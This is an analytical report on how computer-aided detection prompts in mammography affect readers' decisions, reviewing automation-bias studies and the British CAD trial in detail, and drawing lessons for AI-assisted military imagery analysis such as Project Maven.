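# Computer-aided detection in mammography as a precedent for imagery intelligence

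## How computer prompts are used in reading mammograms and overhead images

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks places on a medical image that may show disease. It has been used most in breast cancer screening, where American radiologists have worked since 1998 with computer marks on mammograms, the X-ray images of the breast. Military and intelligence analysts now work in a similar way with satellite and drone images, on which software outlines vehicles, ships and buildings. In both fields the software is an aid that marks or scores images for a human, who then decides. A prompt is a single mark that the aid places on an image to draw the human's attention.

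Researchers have studied how prompts affect mammogram readers' decisions using experiments, the records of hundreds of thousands of women, and randomised trials. Governments have published far less about how prompts affect imagery analysts, so this report looks to mammography as a precedent. The value of that precedent depends on how similar the two jobs are.

### Reading a screening mammogram

Screening programmes invite women who have no symptoms. A reader (a radiologist or, in some countries, a trained radiographer or breast clinician) looks at four images of each woman, two views of each breast, and decides whether to pass the screen as normal or recall her for further tests. Nearly all the screens are normal. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) pooled 625,625 digital screens that 271 American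 radiologists had interpreted between 2003 and 2009. Doctors diagnosed 3,159 breast cancers within a year of those screens, about one for every two hundred. A cancer may show only as a faint density or a few specks of calcium.

European programmes usually have two readers interpret each mammogram to guard against oversights. In the United States one reader is the norm, and CAD was introduced as a cheaper "second pair of eyes", as the review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* puts it. The FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, approved the first CAD product for mammography, the ImageChecker M1000, on 26 June 1998. Under the approval, the reader first examines the unmarked images and forms an opinion, then calls up the prompts and re-examines the marked places to decide whether any of them warrants recalling the patient. The reader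 must also keep any suspicious finding that the software has left unmarked. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* sets out both rules.

If readers follow this procedure, prompts can add recalls but never cancel one, so readers still catch every cancer they would have found alone. The only possible harm is that more healthy women are recalled. If CAD does make readers miss cancers, they must be departing from the procedure, perhaps by hurrying the first look because a second is coming, or by taking a finding less seriously once they see that it has no prompt.

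Most prompts are false, so working with CAD consists largely of dismissing them. Lehman and colleagues considered the most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit, a 20% gain in cancers found. At that rate, the software would help find one additional cancer per thousand women screened, while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites one study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

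### Measures and types of error

A small table of counts illustrates most of the terms. It assumes 10,000 screens with cancer in 50 of them and applies the rates that Lehman and colleagues measured for mammograms read with CAD, with counts rounded to whole numbers.

| | Recalled | Passed as normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 43 | 7 | 50 |
| No cancer | 836 | 9,114 | 9,950 |
| All screens | 879 | 9,121 | 10,000 |

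Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader reports, here 43 of 50. Specificity is the share of cancer-free screens that the reader passes as clear, here 9,114 of 9,950, or 91.6%. Prevalence is the share of images that contain what the reader is looking for, here 0.5%. All three terms apply to overhead imagery if "target" replaces "cancer". The seven missed cancers would later be diagnosed as interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a screen was read as normal.

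Filling in such a table requires ground truth, which is later, independent knowledge of what each image showed. Lehman and colleagues obtained it by linking the screening mammograms to tumour registries and following each woman for a year or until her next screening, whichever came first.

Prevalence has a strong effect on what a positive report is worth. With prevalence *p*, sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, the share of recalls that turn out to be cancer is

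*p* × *Se* / [*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)].

In the table, about one recall in twenty is correct. If the same reader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, read a test set in which half the cases were cancers, about nine recalls in ten would be correct. Laboratory studies often use sets enriched with cancers because a natural sample would need thousands of cases to yield a few dozen cancers. Their results therefore need adjusting for prevalence before anyone applies them to a clinic, or to a search for a single missile launcher in a desert.

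A reader who recalls women on slighter suspicion will catch more cancers but also recall more healthy women, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal. Each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold of suspicion. The reader in the table is at about 0.85 on the vertical axis and 0.08 on the horizontal. Guessing produces a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it, and a perfect reader's curve would have an area of 1.

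An aid can raise sensitivity in two ways. It may only make readers more willing to recall patients, which moves them along the same ROC curve, or it may help them tell cancer from normal tissue, which raises the curve. The number of additional cancers or targets found is not enough to distinguish these effects without the number of false alarms.

The remaining terms concern the human's response to the aid. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. For work with images this means following the aid's output, or the absence of output, in place of one's own full examination. It produces two kinds of error:

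- An omission error is a miss that occurs because the aid gave no prompt. A reader passes a visible tumour, or an analyst passes a visible launcher, that the software had left unmarked.
- A commission error is a false report that occurs because the aid gave a wrong prompt. A reader recalls a healthy woman over a marked fold of normal tissue, or an analyst reports a marked farm vehicle as a military one.

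Both definitions require a causal link between the computer aid and the error. A reader who misses an unmarked cancer may have missed it anyway, as readers did before CAD existed. To show that the missing prompt caused the error, a researcher has to know how often readers miss the same cancer with no aid, and a log of mistakes from a clinic or an intelligence agency does not contain that comparison.

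### How CAD spread in the United States

FDA approval alone did not lead to wide use of CAD. In 2001, three years after approval, American radiologists read fewer than 5% of screening mammograms with CAD, according to Lehman and colleagues. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, began to pay more for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. The review *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the higher payment to a shortage of skilled mammogram readers caused by low fees.

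In the registries that Lehman and colleagues studied, the share of screens that were both digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, although part of this rise reflects the change from film to digital images. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that by 2016 more than 92% of American facilities offering digital mammography had a CAD system. CAD cost more than $400 million a year. Money seems to explain the speed of adoption better than proof of benefit does. Lehman and colleagues called the evidence for better accuracy sparse, and their own large study found no improvement.

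### Overhead imagery and the Maven programme

An imagery analyst interprets satellite, aircraft or drone images for military or intelligence purposes, and answers a less narrowly defined question than whether to recall a patient for more tests. The main American employer of these analysts is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). In *Transforming Terrain*, the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of a public talk, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, divided its work into targeting, warning and safety of navigation. In targeting, analysts have to find an object and then positively identify it, which means telling a commander how confident they are that it is military and not civilian. In warning, they establish what equipment and behaviour are normal at a place and look for departures.

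Whitworth contrasted his analysts' work with face recognition at an airport, where the traveller volunteers and the face fills about 80% of the frame. They search for objects that fill roughly two hundred-thousandths of one percent of the field of view (he said he had blurred the exact figure), often where an adversary is trying to hide them.

*Human-On-The-Loop*, a 2020 essay by Arthur, Ayers and colleagues, stresses that much of an analyst's skill lies in knowing the area. An analyst builds up a mental picture of a region over time and reads each new image against it, together with intercepted signals, reports from human sources, and geography and history. The writers, three NGA staff members and one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, also worried that analysts who process fewer images will lose their feel for signs that are hard to detect.

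Software has been cueing these analysts for years. In 2015 Robert Cardillo, then the agency's director, told Defense One about programs that flagged objects that had recently appeared in an area or disappeared from it (*The Pentagon's Cartographers Won't Be Robots Anytime Soon*). In the same article, Paul Weise, a retired official, recalled that the agency had repeatedly switched off promising tools because correcting their false interpretations took more time than the tools saved.

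The present system, Project Maven, is much larger. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to drone footage, and NGA took over its imagery work in January 2023. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* distinguishes two things now called Maven. NGA Maven is the set of tools that analyse images and video. Maven Smart System is a wider platform, built by Palantir, on which commanders see detections together with other military data. On its screens, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The yellow boxes are prompts in the same sense as CAD marks.

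NGA Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025 (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Ten months later, the agency's deputy director told Congress that it had more than 30,000 (Markham, 2026, *National Security Space Programs*). Markham also credited the programme with millions of detections and said that other automated tools, for detecting change and extracting features, do about 30% of basic analytic work. A Pentagon memo of 9 March 2026 made Maven Smart System a permanent budget programme and ordered oversight of Maven moved from NGA to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. By September, the platform was also supporting logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

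Nearly all the published measures of benefit concern speed or volume. Markham relayed reports from military commands that Maven had cut the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80% "in some cases". Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year. On accuracy, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists models that "meet or exceed human detection" among Maven's contributions, but gives no sensitivity, specificity or test conditions. NGA's accreditation scheme had passed two models by May 2025, but accrediting a model does not measure how well a person performs with it. Early laboratory studies of CAD also failed to measure this. Lehman and colleagues observe that those studies measured how many cancers the software could mark on selected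 mammograms, and that its high scores did not lead to more cancers found in practice.

### Three uses of an aid

"AI-assisted imagery analysis" can refer to at least three arrangements, which expose the human to different errors. A single detection may pass through more than one of them before it reaches a commander.

In CAD as the FDA approved it, the software adds prompts to an image that a human reads anyway. Similarly, an analyst may search a whole scene with Maven's boxes drawn on it. In both cases, the human has the chance to find what the software missed. However, neither NGA's public description of Maven nor Markham's testimony mentions a counterpart to CAD's read-first rule, so an analyst may well see the boxes from the start and never form an unaided opinion.

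In triage, the aid's score decides which images humans examine and how many humans examine each. Systems at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) sift incoming data and send what the agency calls tip-offs and alerts. Defense One (2025) describes software analysing satellite data and then alerting analysts. The motive is the volume of data, which NGA expects could triple over five to ten years. Markham reported strong demand from military commands for tools to triage imagery quickly. If the software overlooks a launcher and ranks the image low, an analyst may never open it, and the launcher then goes unreported even though no one deferred to a machine.

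**NGA passes on some detections with little human review.** In June 2025 Whitworth said that NGA was circulating some products labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and that no human hands had touched them. According to Breaking Defense, the label also indicates whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. NGA also buys detections. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract under which Maxar, a satellite company, delivers automated detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars within hours of taking the images. NGA's analysts may still review these detections.

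People still have a role after the software makes a detection. Whitworth acknowledged that targeting, warning and navigation may need a human to double-check the model, and Palantir maintains, according to Newsmax, that humans select and approve targets. But approving a detection is a narrower task than reading an image. The person who approves can reject a false detection, given enough time and a good enough picture, but has little opportunity to notice a target that the software never reported.

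## The City University experiments on cancers the software missed

Much of the evidence that a missing prompt can lead a reader to miss a cancer comes from four researchers at City University, London. Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini studied software reliability, and Peter Ayton was a psychologist. They wanted to collect more data on one kind of software failure than a recent British trial had supplied, not to show that CAD does harm. The trial had found that CAD made no difference on average.

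### The British trial

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, tested the ImageChecker for the National Health Service's breast screening programme. One hope was that a radiographer with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians from five screening centres read 180 cases, including 60 cancers. Routine screening had found 40 of the cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists classed as misses after reviewing the earlier films.

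Every reader judged every case twice, once with CAD and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. For the readings with CAD, they had the films on a viewer and a paper printout of the prompts. Because this design compares readers with themselves, differences in skill between readers cannot be mistaken for an effect of the software.

The trial found no significant effect from CAD. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 76% to 80% both with and without CAD. For specificity, it ran from 81% to 87% with CAD and from 81% to 86% without. Taylor and colleagues then ran a second experiment on 120 cases chosen to favour CAD. A reader had previously missed all 44 of the cancers, and the researchers preferred cancers that the software marked. With CAD, sensitivity among 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%, just short of statistical significance.

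An average effect near zero could mean that readers ignored the prompts, or that the prompts helped on some cases and hurt on others. The City group obtained the trial's raw data to find out. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues calculated that readers who made perfect use of every correct prompt would have gained about ten percentage points of sensitivity. Readers with CAD still passed correctly prompted cancers as normal 279 times.

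Readers changed their decision about a cancer between the two readings in 422 of 2,988 pairs, for the better in 220 and for the worse in 202. Where CAD had marked the cancer, 147 changes were for the better and 113 for the worse. Where CAD had missed it, 73 were for the better and 89 for the worse. The difference between marked and missed cancers is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the test treats all the pairs as independent when they come from the same 50 readers and 60 cancers. Readers also change their minds between two readings for no particular reason, so many of the 422 changes probably had nothing to do with CAD.

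### A test set full of software misses

The trial contained only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, too few for the City group to estimate how likely a reader is to err when the software has erred. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), drawing on the archive of R2 Technology, the ImageChecker's maker. Thirty of the cases were cancers. CAD had correctly prompted ten of them, placed prompts only in the wrong places on eleven, and placed no prompt on nine. It had thus missed 20 of the 30 cancers, compared with roughly a third or fewer of those in the trial.

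The researchers took care to hide this change, because readers who noticed it might have stopped relying on the software. They kept the size of the set and the number of correctly prompted cancers close to those of the trial, and they did not warn the readers that the software would do worse.

In Study 1, 20 readers who had all taken part in the trial read the new set once, with CAD. Their average sensitivity was 52%, against 76% for readings with CAD in the trial. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, so they could not tell whether CAD had misled the readers or the cancers were simply hard to see. To find out, they ran Study 2, in which 19 other readers judged the same 60 cases without CAD. Their average sensitivity was 68%. Average specificity was 90% with CAD and 86% without, a difference that was not significant.

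The table shows the share of correct decisions for each type of case. The readers in Study 2 saw no prompts, so for them the categories only sort the cases by what CAD had done.

| Type of case | Cases | With CAD (Study 1) | Without CAD (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly prompted | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no prompt | 9 | 21% | 46% |
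| Normal, with prompts | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no prompt | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The difference in sensitivity was largest for unprompted cancers, which made up less than a third of the cancers but accounted for about half of the overall difference. The difference was significant for unprompted and wrongly prompted cancers but not for correctly prompted ones.

Study 2 provides the baseline needed to judge whether CAD caused omission errors. Readers with CAD in Study 1 missed 79% of the cancers the software had not marked, while readers without CAD in Study 2 missed 54% of the same cancers. About two-thirds of the misses in Study 1 would therefore probably have happened anyway. The software and the readers tended to fail on the same difficult images.

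*Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, a later conference abstract by the same group (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), gives the contrast for unprompted cancers as 46% against 88%. Both numbers appear in the Study 2 column above, but the 88% there is for normal cases, so the abstract probably contains a copying error.

Some of the cancers may have been invisible. Six experienced readers from Study 2 looked at the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. Based on their answers, Alberdi and colleagues classed six cancers as probably undetectable by mammography and repeated the analysis without them. Sensitivity was then 61% with CAD and 73% without, still a significant difference. For unprompted cancers, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without, but only five such cancers remained, a small sample of what software can miss, however many readers examine them.

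Comparing the numbers before and after this correction also shows how often readers recalled the women in the six excluded cases. Four of the six had no prompt. Readers without CAD recalled the women in those four cases about 36% of the time, three times as often as they recalled women whose normal mammograms had no prompt. Readers with CAD recalled the same women about 6% of the time. Either the cancers were at least partly visible, or something else in these dense, poorly imaged breasts looked suspicious to readers without CAD.

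### Discrimination and willingness to recall

The group with CAD found fewer cancers but also recalled fewer healthy women. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a stricter threshold for recall, rather than a weaker ability to tell cancer from normal tissue. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that each mammogram produces some level of suspicion in the reader, that these levels follow one bell curve for normal cases and another, higher one for cancers, and that the reader recalls every case above a fixed threshold. If the two curves have the same spread, the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is

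*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the sensitivity, *F* is the share of normal cases recalled, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. This distance is the discriminability. The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, is

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *c* means that the reader is less willing to recall. For the group without CAD, *H* is 0.68 and *F* is 0.14, so *d′* = 0.47 + 1.08 = 1.55. For the group with CAD, *H* is 0.52 and *F* is 0.10, so *d′* = 0.05 + 1.28 = 1.33. The threshold *c* is 0.31 without CAD and 0.62 with it. A group with a *d′* of 1.55 that recalled only 10% of normal cases would have a sensitivity of about 60%. On this estimate, the stricter threshold accounts for about half of the 16-point gap in sensitivity, and poorer discrimination accounts for the rest.

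The drop in discriminability depends heavily on which published figures one uses. The paper gives an average specificity of 90% for Study 1, but its breakdown gives 92% and 94% for the two kinds of normal case, which cannot average to 90%. The breakdown implies about 93% for Study 1 and 88% for Study 2. The next table repeats the calculation with those values, and then for the unprompted cases alone.

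| Figures used | *d′* without CAD | *d′* with CAD | *c* without CAD | *c* with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported averages | 1.55 | 1.33 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Specificity from the breakdown | 1.62 | 1.54 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Unprompted cases only | 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.18 |

In all three sets of figures, the group with CAD was clearly less willing to recall patients. The loss of discriminability almost disappears in the second row, so the averages do not establish that CAD made readers worse at telling cancer from normal tissue.

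The calculation is rough in other ways too. It treats 20 people with different thresholds as one average reader, uses a single point on the ROC curve for each group, and has no margin of error. It also cannot show why the group with CAD was stricter. The difference between failing to see a tumour and seeing it but deciding not to report it matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent the error, even though the patient's cancer goes unreported either way.

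### Other explanations for the gap

The researchers conceived Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, against six of the 19 without. It is hard to know which way this imbalance would affect the result, since the trial had found no significant difference between radiologists and radiographers. The two groups also marked their findings on different materials, a printed copy of the mammogram for readers with CAD and a diagram of the breasts for readers without.

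The results for correctly prompted cancers are a stronger reason for caution. Readers with CAD recalled 81% of these cancers, while readers without it recalled 90%, even though the software had marked the cancers correctly. The difference could be chance, or the readers with CAD could have been less willing to recall any case, whatever the software did. On a bell curve, the fall from 90% to 81% is a shift of 0.4 standard deviations. The same shift would cut recalls of wrongly prompted cancers from 66% to 50% (the observed figure was 53%) and recalls of unprompted cancers from 46% to 31% (the observed figure was 21%).

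A general difference in strictness could account for the whole gap on wrongly prompted cancers and for 15 of the 25 points on unprompted ones. Without the six doubtful cancers, it would account for about 16 of the remaining 21 points. A specific effect of missing prompts could explain the rest, but that effect is much smaller than the raw difference between 21% and 46% suggests. CAD may also have caused the general strictness, but comparing two groups of different people cannot show whether it did.

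One possible cause is that readers in Study 1 saw unusually few prompts. Alberdi and colleagues wanted to keep CAD's specificity, the share of normal cases on which it places no prompt, about the same as in the trial. Their text gives it as 27%, but their table of cases lists 18 unprompted cases among the 30 normals, which is 60%. In the trial, only about 21 of the 120 normal cases (18%) had no prompt, by the counts in the group's reanalysis. If the table is right, the tool prompted much less often in Study 1 than readers were used to, and this alone may have made them more reluctant to recall anyone.

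The readers had also learned to trust a more sensitive tool. Fewer than one in five of the cases without a prompt were cancers in the trial, compared with one in three in the new set. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought that CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. Study 1 therefore measured how experts behave when a familiar aid becomes much less sensitive without their knowledge. That can happen outside a laboratory, but it differs from ordinary use of a tool whose performance is stable.

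Both groups read the same 60 cases, so the high share of cancers cannot by itself explain why their results differed. The size of the effect may still not carry over to a clinic. Alberdi and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists read differently when disease is common, and a reader who expects hardly any cancers may treat an unmarked image differently from one who has just seen several.

### Comparisons within the same readers

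Studies that compare the same readers with and without CAD avoid the problem of mismatched groups, and they find smaller effects. According to the 2005 reanalysis of the British trial by Alberdi and colleagues, readers made the wrong decision on 57.1% of CAD-missed cancers without the software and 59.4% with it, which was not a significant difference. The absence of prompts had a clearer, beneficial effect on normal cases. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of the unprompted normal cases without CAD and 9.7% when they could see that it had marked nothing.

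A reader may recall a woman with cancer because of a harmless shadow, so the decision to recall her does not show whether the reader saw the cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, examined the paper forms on which the trial's readers had marked each suspicious area. They studied 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, and found that 13.5% of the recalls were based on some feature other than the cancer. There were 196 such recalls with CAD and 196 without.

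The forms also showed that, with CAD, readers marked correctly prompted features of the cancers 1.6 percentage points more often and features without a correct prompt 4.7 points less often. Both changes were statistically significant, and they largely cancelled out across all the features. This is better evidence that a missing prompt affects what readers report than the contrast between Studies 1 and 2, because the same people looked at the same features with and without CAD. It also suggests an effect of a few points in a set where CAD performed as readers expected. In 2013, the City group returned to the trial data to ask which readers gained from CAD and which lost.

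Stephen Taplin and colleagues in Seattle found a similar pattern in American data. As Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports, they drew 341 of more than 56,000 screening mammograms taken between 1996 and 1998. About a third of the women stayed free of cancer for two years, a third developed it within a year, and a third developed it in the second year. Nineteen radiologists read the set with and without CAD in sessions six months apart.

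Overall sensitivity for cancers that appeared within a year changed little, from 63.2% without CAD to 62% with it. For cancers that CAD had marked, sensitivity was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. For cancers that CAD had not marked, sensitivity fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it. The interaction between using CAD and whether it had marked the cancer was statistically significant, and it also appeared among cancers from the second year.

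The fall of about seven points is less than a third of the 25-point difference between Studies 1 and 2, but it does not come from comparing two different groups of readers. Radiologists with CAD also cleared more healthy women. Specificity rose by three points, which Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006) equates to 30 fewer women per thousand sent for further tests. Taplin suggested that the radiologists may have been deferring to the software. A stricter threshold for unmarked findings would produce both changes.

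An earlier experiment found a similar effect. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001), radiologists looked for masses and calcium specks on digitised mammograms while the accuracy of the prompts varied. When the prompts were less accurate, the radiologists missed more abnormalities in the areas without prompts. Varying the prompts deliberately tests whether they cause misses more directly than comparing prompted cancers with unprompted ones, which are usually harder to see.

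### Studies that found no harm

CAD sometimes makes readers recall more women rather than fewer. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including the earlier mammograms of 31 women who later had interval cancers. CAD marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of women without cancer whom they recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

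On these averages, *d′* works out at 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it, so the radiologists became more willing to recall but no better at telling cancer from normal tissue. The software prompted 82% of the normal cases in this test, against 40% in the City set, according to the City paper's table. That difference may explain why readers became more willing to recall in this test but less willing in the City one, though two studies with different readers and cases cannot prove it.

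The study least favourable to the City group's conclusion is *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2014). Radiologists used two commercial CAD products to interpret cases from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), an American trial that enrolled women between 2001 and 2003. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.71 without CAD and 0.72 with either product. Neither difference was significant, nor were the changes in sensitivity and specificity. According to AuntMinnie's *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, the researchers wrote that the readers "rarely changed their diagnostic decision after the addition of CAD".

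If readers seldom change their decisions, prompts can do little good or harm. However, the wording suggests that the radiologists formed an opinion before they saw any prompts, as the FDA's procedure requires. Such a test can detect readers who drop a finding because the software did not mark it, but not readers who search less carefully from the start because they expect prompts. Its averages could also hide opposite effects on marked and unmarked cancers, as the British trial's averages did.

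Gilbert, McGee and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour*, directly examined missing prompts in an evaluation within the British screening programme. They concluded that the radiologist was "not adversely influenced when CAD did not prompt an abnormality". This conclusion refers to a single radiologist, and R2 Technology had lent the equipment. Even so, the finding conflicts with Taplin's result and with the City group's analysis of individual features. One careful reader may well keep an unmarked finding that others would drop, and an effect of five to seven points would be easy to miss without many readers and many unmarked cancers.

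## Which readers and which cancers were affected

The balance between CAD's gains on some cancers and its losses on others depends on the mix of cancers that readers see. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, set out the arithmetic. If CAD misses a share *m* of cancers, a reader's overall chance of missing a cancer is

P(reader misses) = (1 − *m*) × P(reader misses, given a correct prompt) + *m* × P(reader misses, given that CAD misses).

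The 2005 reanalysis of the British trial by Alberdi and colleagues supplies the numbers. The table shows the share of cancers that readers missed.

| Type of cancer | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly prompted by CAD | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Missed by CAD | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| All cancers | 24.7% | 24.2% |

CAD had correctly prompted three-quarters of the cancers. Readers' miss rate fell by 1.6 points on those cancers and rose by 2.3 points on the rest, so their overall miss rate fell by half a point. If CAD had missed more than about 41% of the cancers, the same two changes would have raised the overall miss rate. Neither change is statistically significant, and readers might react differently to a tool that missed so many, so the 41% is only an illustration. But it shows that an average from one set of cases is a poor guide to another set, such as the City group's 2004 set, in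 which CAD had missed two-thirds of the cancers.

The effect of CAD might also depend on the reader. The trial's researchers found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reexamined the question and sorted the cancers by difficulty as well as the readers by ability.

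### Measures of difficulty, ability and impact

In this analysis, a cancer's difficulty is the share of readers who missed it without CAD. A cancer that 30 of the 50 readers missed has a difficulty of 0.6. Most of the trial's cancers were easy by this measure. The average difficulty was 0.24, and all 50 readers recalled the same 18 of the 60 cancers.

For a reader's ability, Povyakalo and colleagues used Youden's index, calculated from the readings without CAD:

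ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

The average reader in the trial had a sensitivity of 75.3% and a specificity of 81.7%, for an ability score of 0.57. A reader who recalled women at random would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. On the ROC plot, the score is the height of the reader's point above the diagonal. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. A reader can score high by recalling very few healthy women, so the highest-scoring readers don't always find the most cancers.

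The effect of CAD on one reader and one cancer is harder to measure, because the trial recorded only two yes-or-no decisions for each pair. Povyakalo and colleagues therefore pooled information from similar pairs. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of an outcome varies with other quantities, to fit one formula to the readings without CAD and another to the readings with it. Each formula gives the probability that a reader of a certain ability recalls a cancer of a certain difficulty. The impact of CAD is the difference between the two:

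impact = P(recall with CAD) − P(recall without CAD).

The largest estimated gain from CAD was for a reader with an ability of 0.51 and a cancer with a difficulty of 0.28. The fitted probability of recall rose by 0.087, from 0.663 without CAD to 0.750 with it. The largest estimated loss was for a reader with an ability of 0.758 and a cancer with a difficulty of 0.50, where the probability fell by 0.225, from 0.735 to 0.510.

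The researchers used a stepwise procedure to choose the shape of the formulas. It tried terms for difficulty, ability and combinations of the two, and kept only those that improved the fit by more than a set penalty. Such a procedure can find patterns that nobody thought to look for, but it can also pick up accidents of the data. As a check, the researchers modelled the changes of decision directly. They estimated the chance that a reader recalls a cancer only with CAD and subtracted the chance that the reader recalls it only without CAD. This gave the same pattern, which rules out a quirk of the fitting method. But both methods used the same readings, so the pattern could still be a quirk of the trial.

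### Gains for most readers and a loss for six

Povyakalo and colleagues plotted the estimated impact of CAD and saw that an ability of about 0.65 roughly separated the readers it helped from those it hindered. They split the readers at that point into 44 less discriminating and six highly discriminating readers, and split the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5 into 45 easier and 15 difficult ones. They then used the readers' actual decisions to compare sensitivity with and without CAD.

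| Readers | Cancers | Sensitivity without CAD | Change with CAD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating | 45 easier | 89.8% | +1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8) |
| 44 less discriminating | 15 difficult | 29.3% | not reported |
| 6 highly discriminating | 45 easier | 92.2% | not reported |
| 6 highly discriminating | 15 difficult | 40.4% | −14.5 points (−25.7 to −3.4) |

The loss is much larger than the gain in percentage points, but it concerns far fewer decisions. The gain of 1.6 points across nearly 2,000 pairs of readings amounts to about 32 extra recalls of women with cancer. The loss of 14.5 points across about 90 pairs amounts to about 13 fewer recalls, from 36 to roughly 23.

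Povyakalo and colleagues attribute the trial's null result to positive and negative effects cancelling out. These counts only partly support this explanation. The 13 lost recalls offset less than half of the 32 gained. The net gain across the whole trial was 18 recalls, so the combined net change in the two unreported groups must have been very small. The average effect was close to zero mainly because most readers gained so little, although it also hid a difference between readers.

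A clinic with different readers or different cancers could get a different result. If all its readers resembled the 44 readers, it might see only the small gain. If it relied on a few very good readers for its hardest cases, it could miss cancers that those readers would have found without computer aid. That risk depends on whether the loss among the six readers was real.

### Reasons to doubt the loss

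Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They drew the dividing line between the groups after looking at the plot, and placed it where it best separated readers who gained from readers who lost. Choosing the line this way tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups, and the published confidence interval does not correct for this. Six readers is also a very small number. The largest estimated loss, from 0.735 to 0.510, applies to a level of ability that only one reader reached.

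Regression to the mean is a rival explanation. The researchers ranked the readers by their unaided readings and then used those same readings as the baseline for judging CAD. Some readers ranked near the top partly by luck, and they would tend to do worse the next time, with or without CAD.

The researchers reply that they do not believe regression to the mean had much influence on the results, because the readers' ability scores had no statistically significant correlation with their unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08). This reply is weak because a real correlation could easily exist despite a p-value of 0.08 with only 50 readers, and sensitivity is one of the two components of the ability score. The six readers did recall more of the difficult cancers without CAD than their colleagues did (40.4% against 29.3%).

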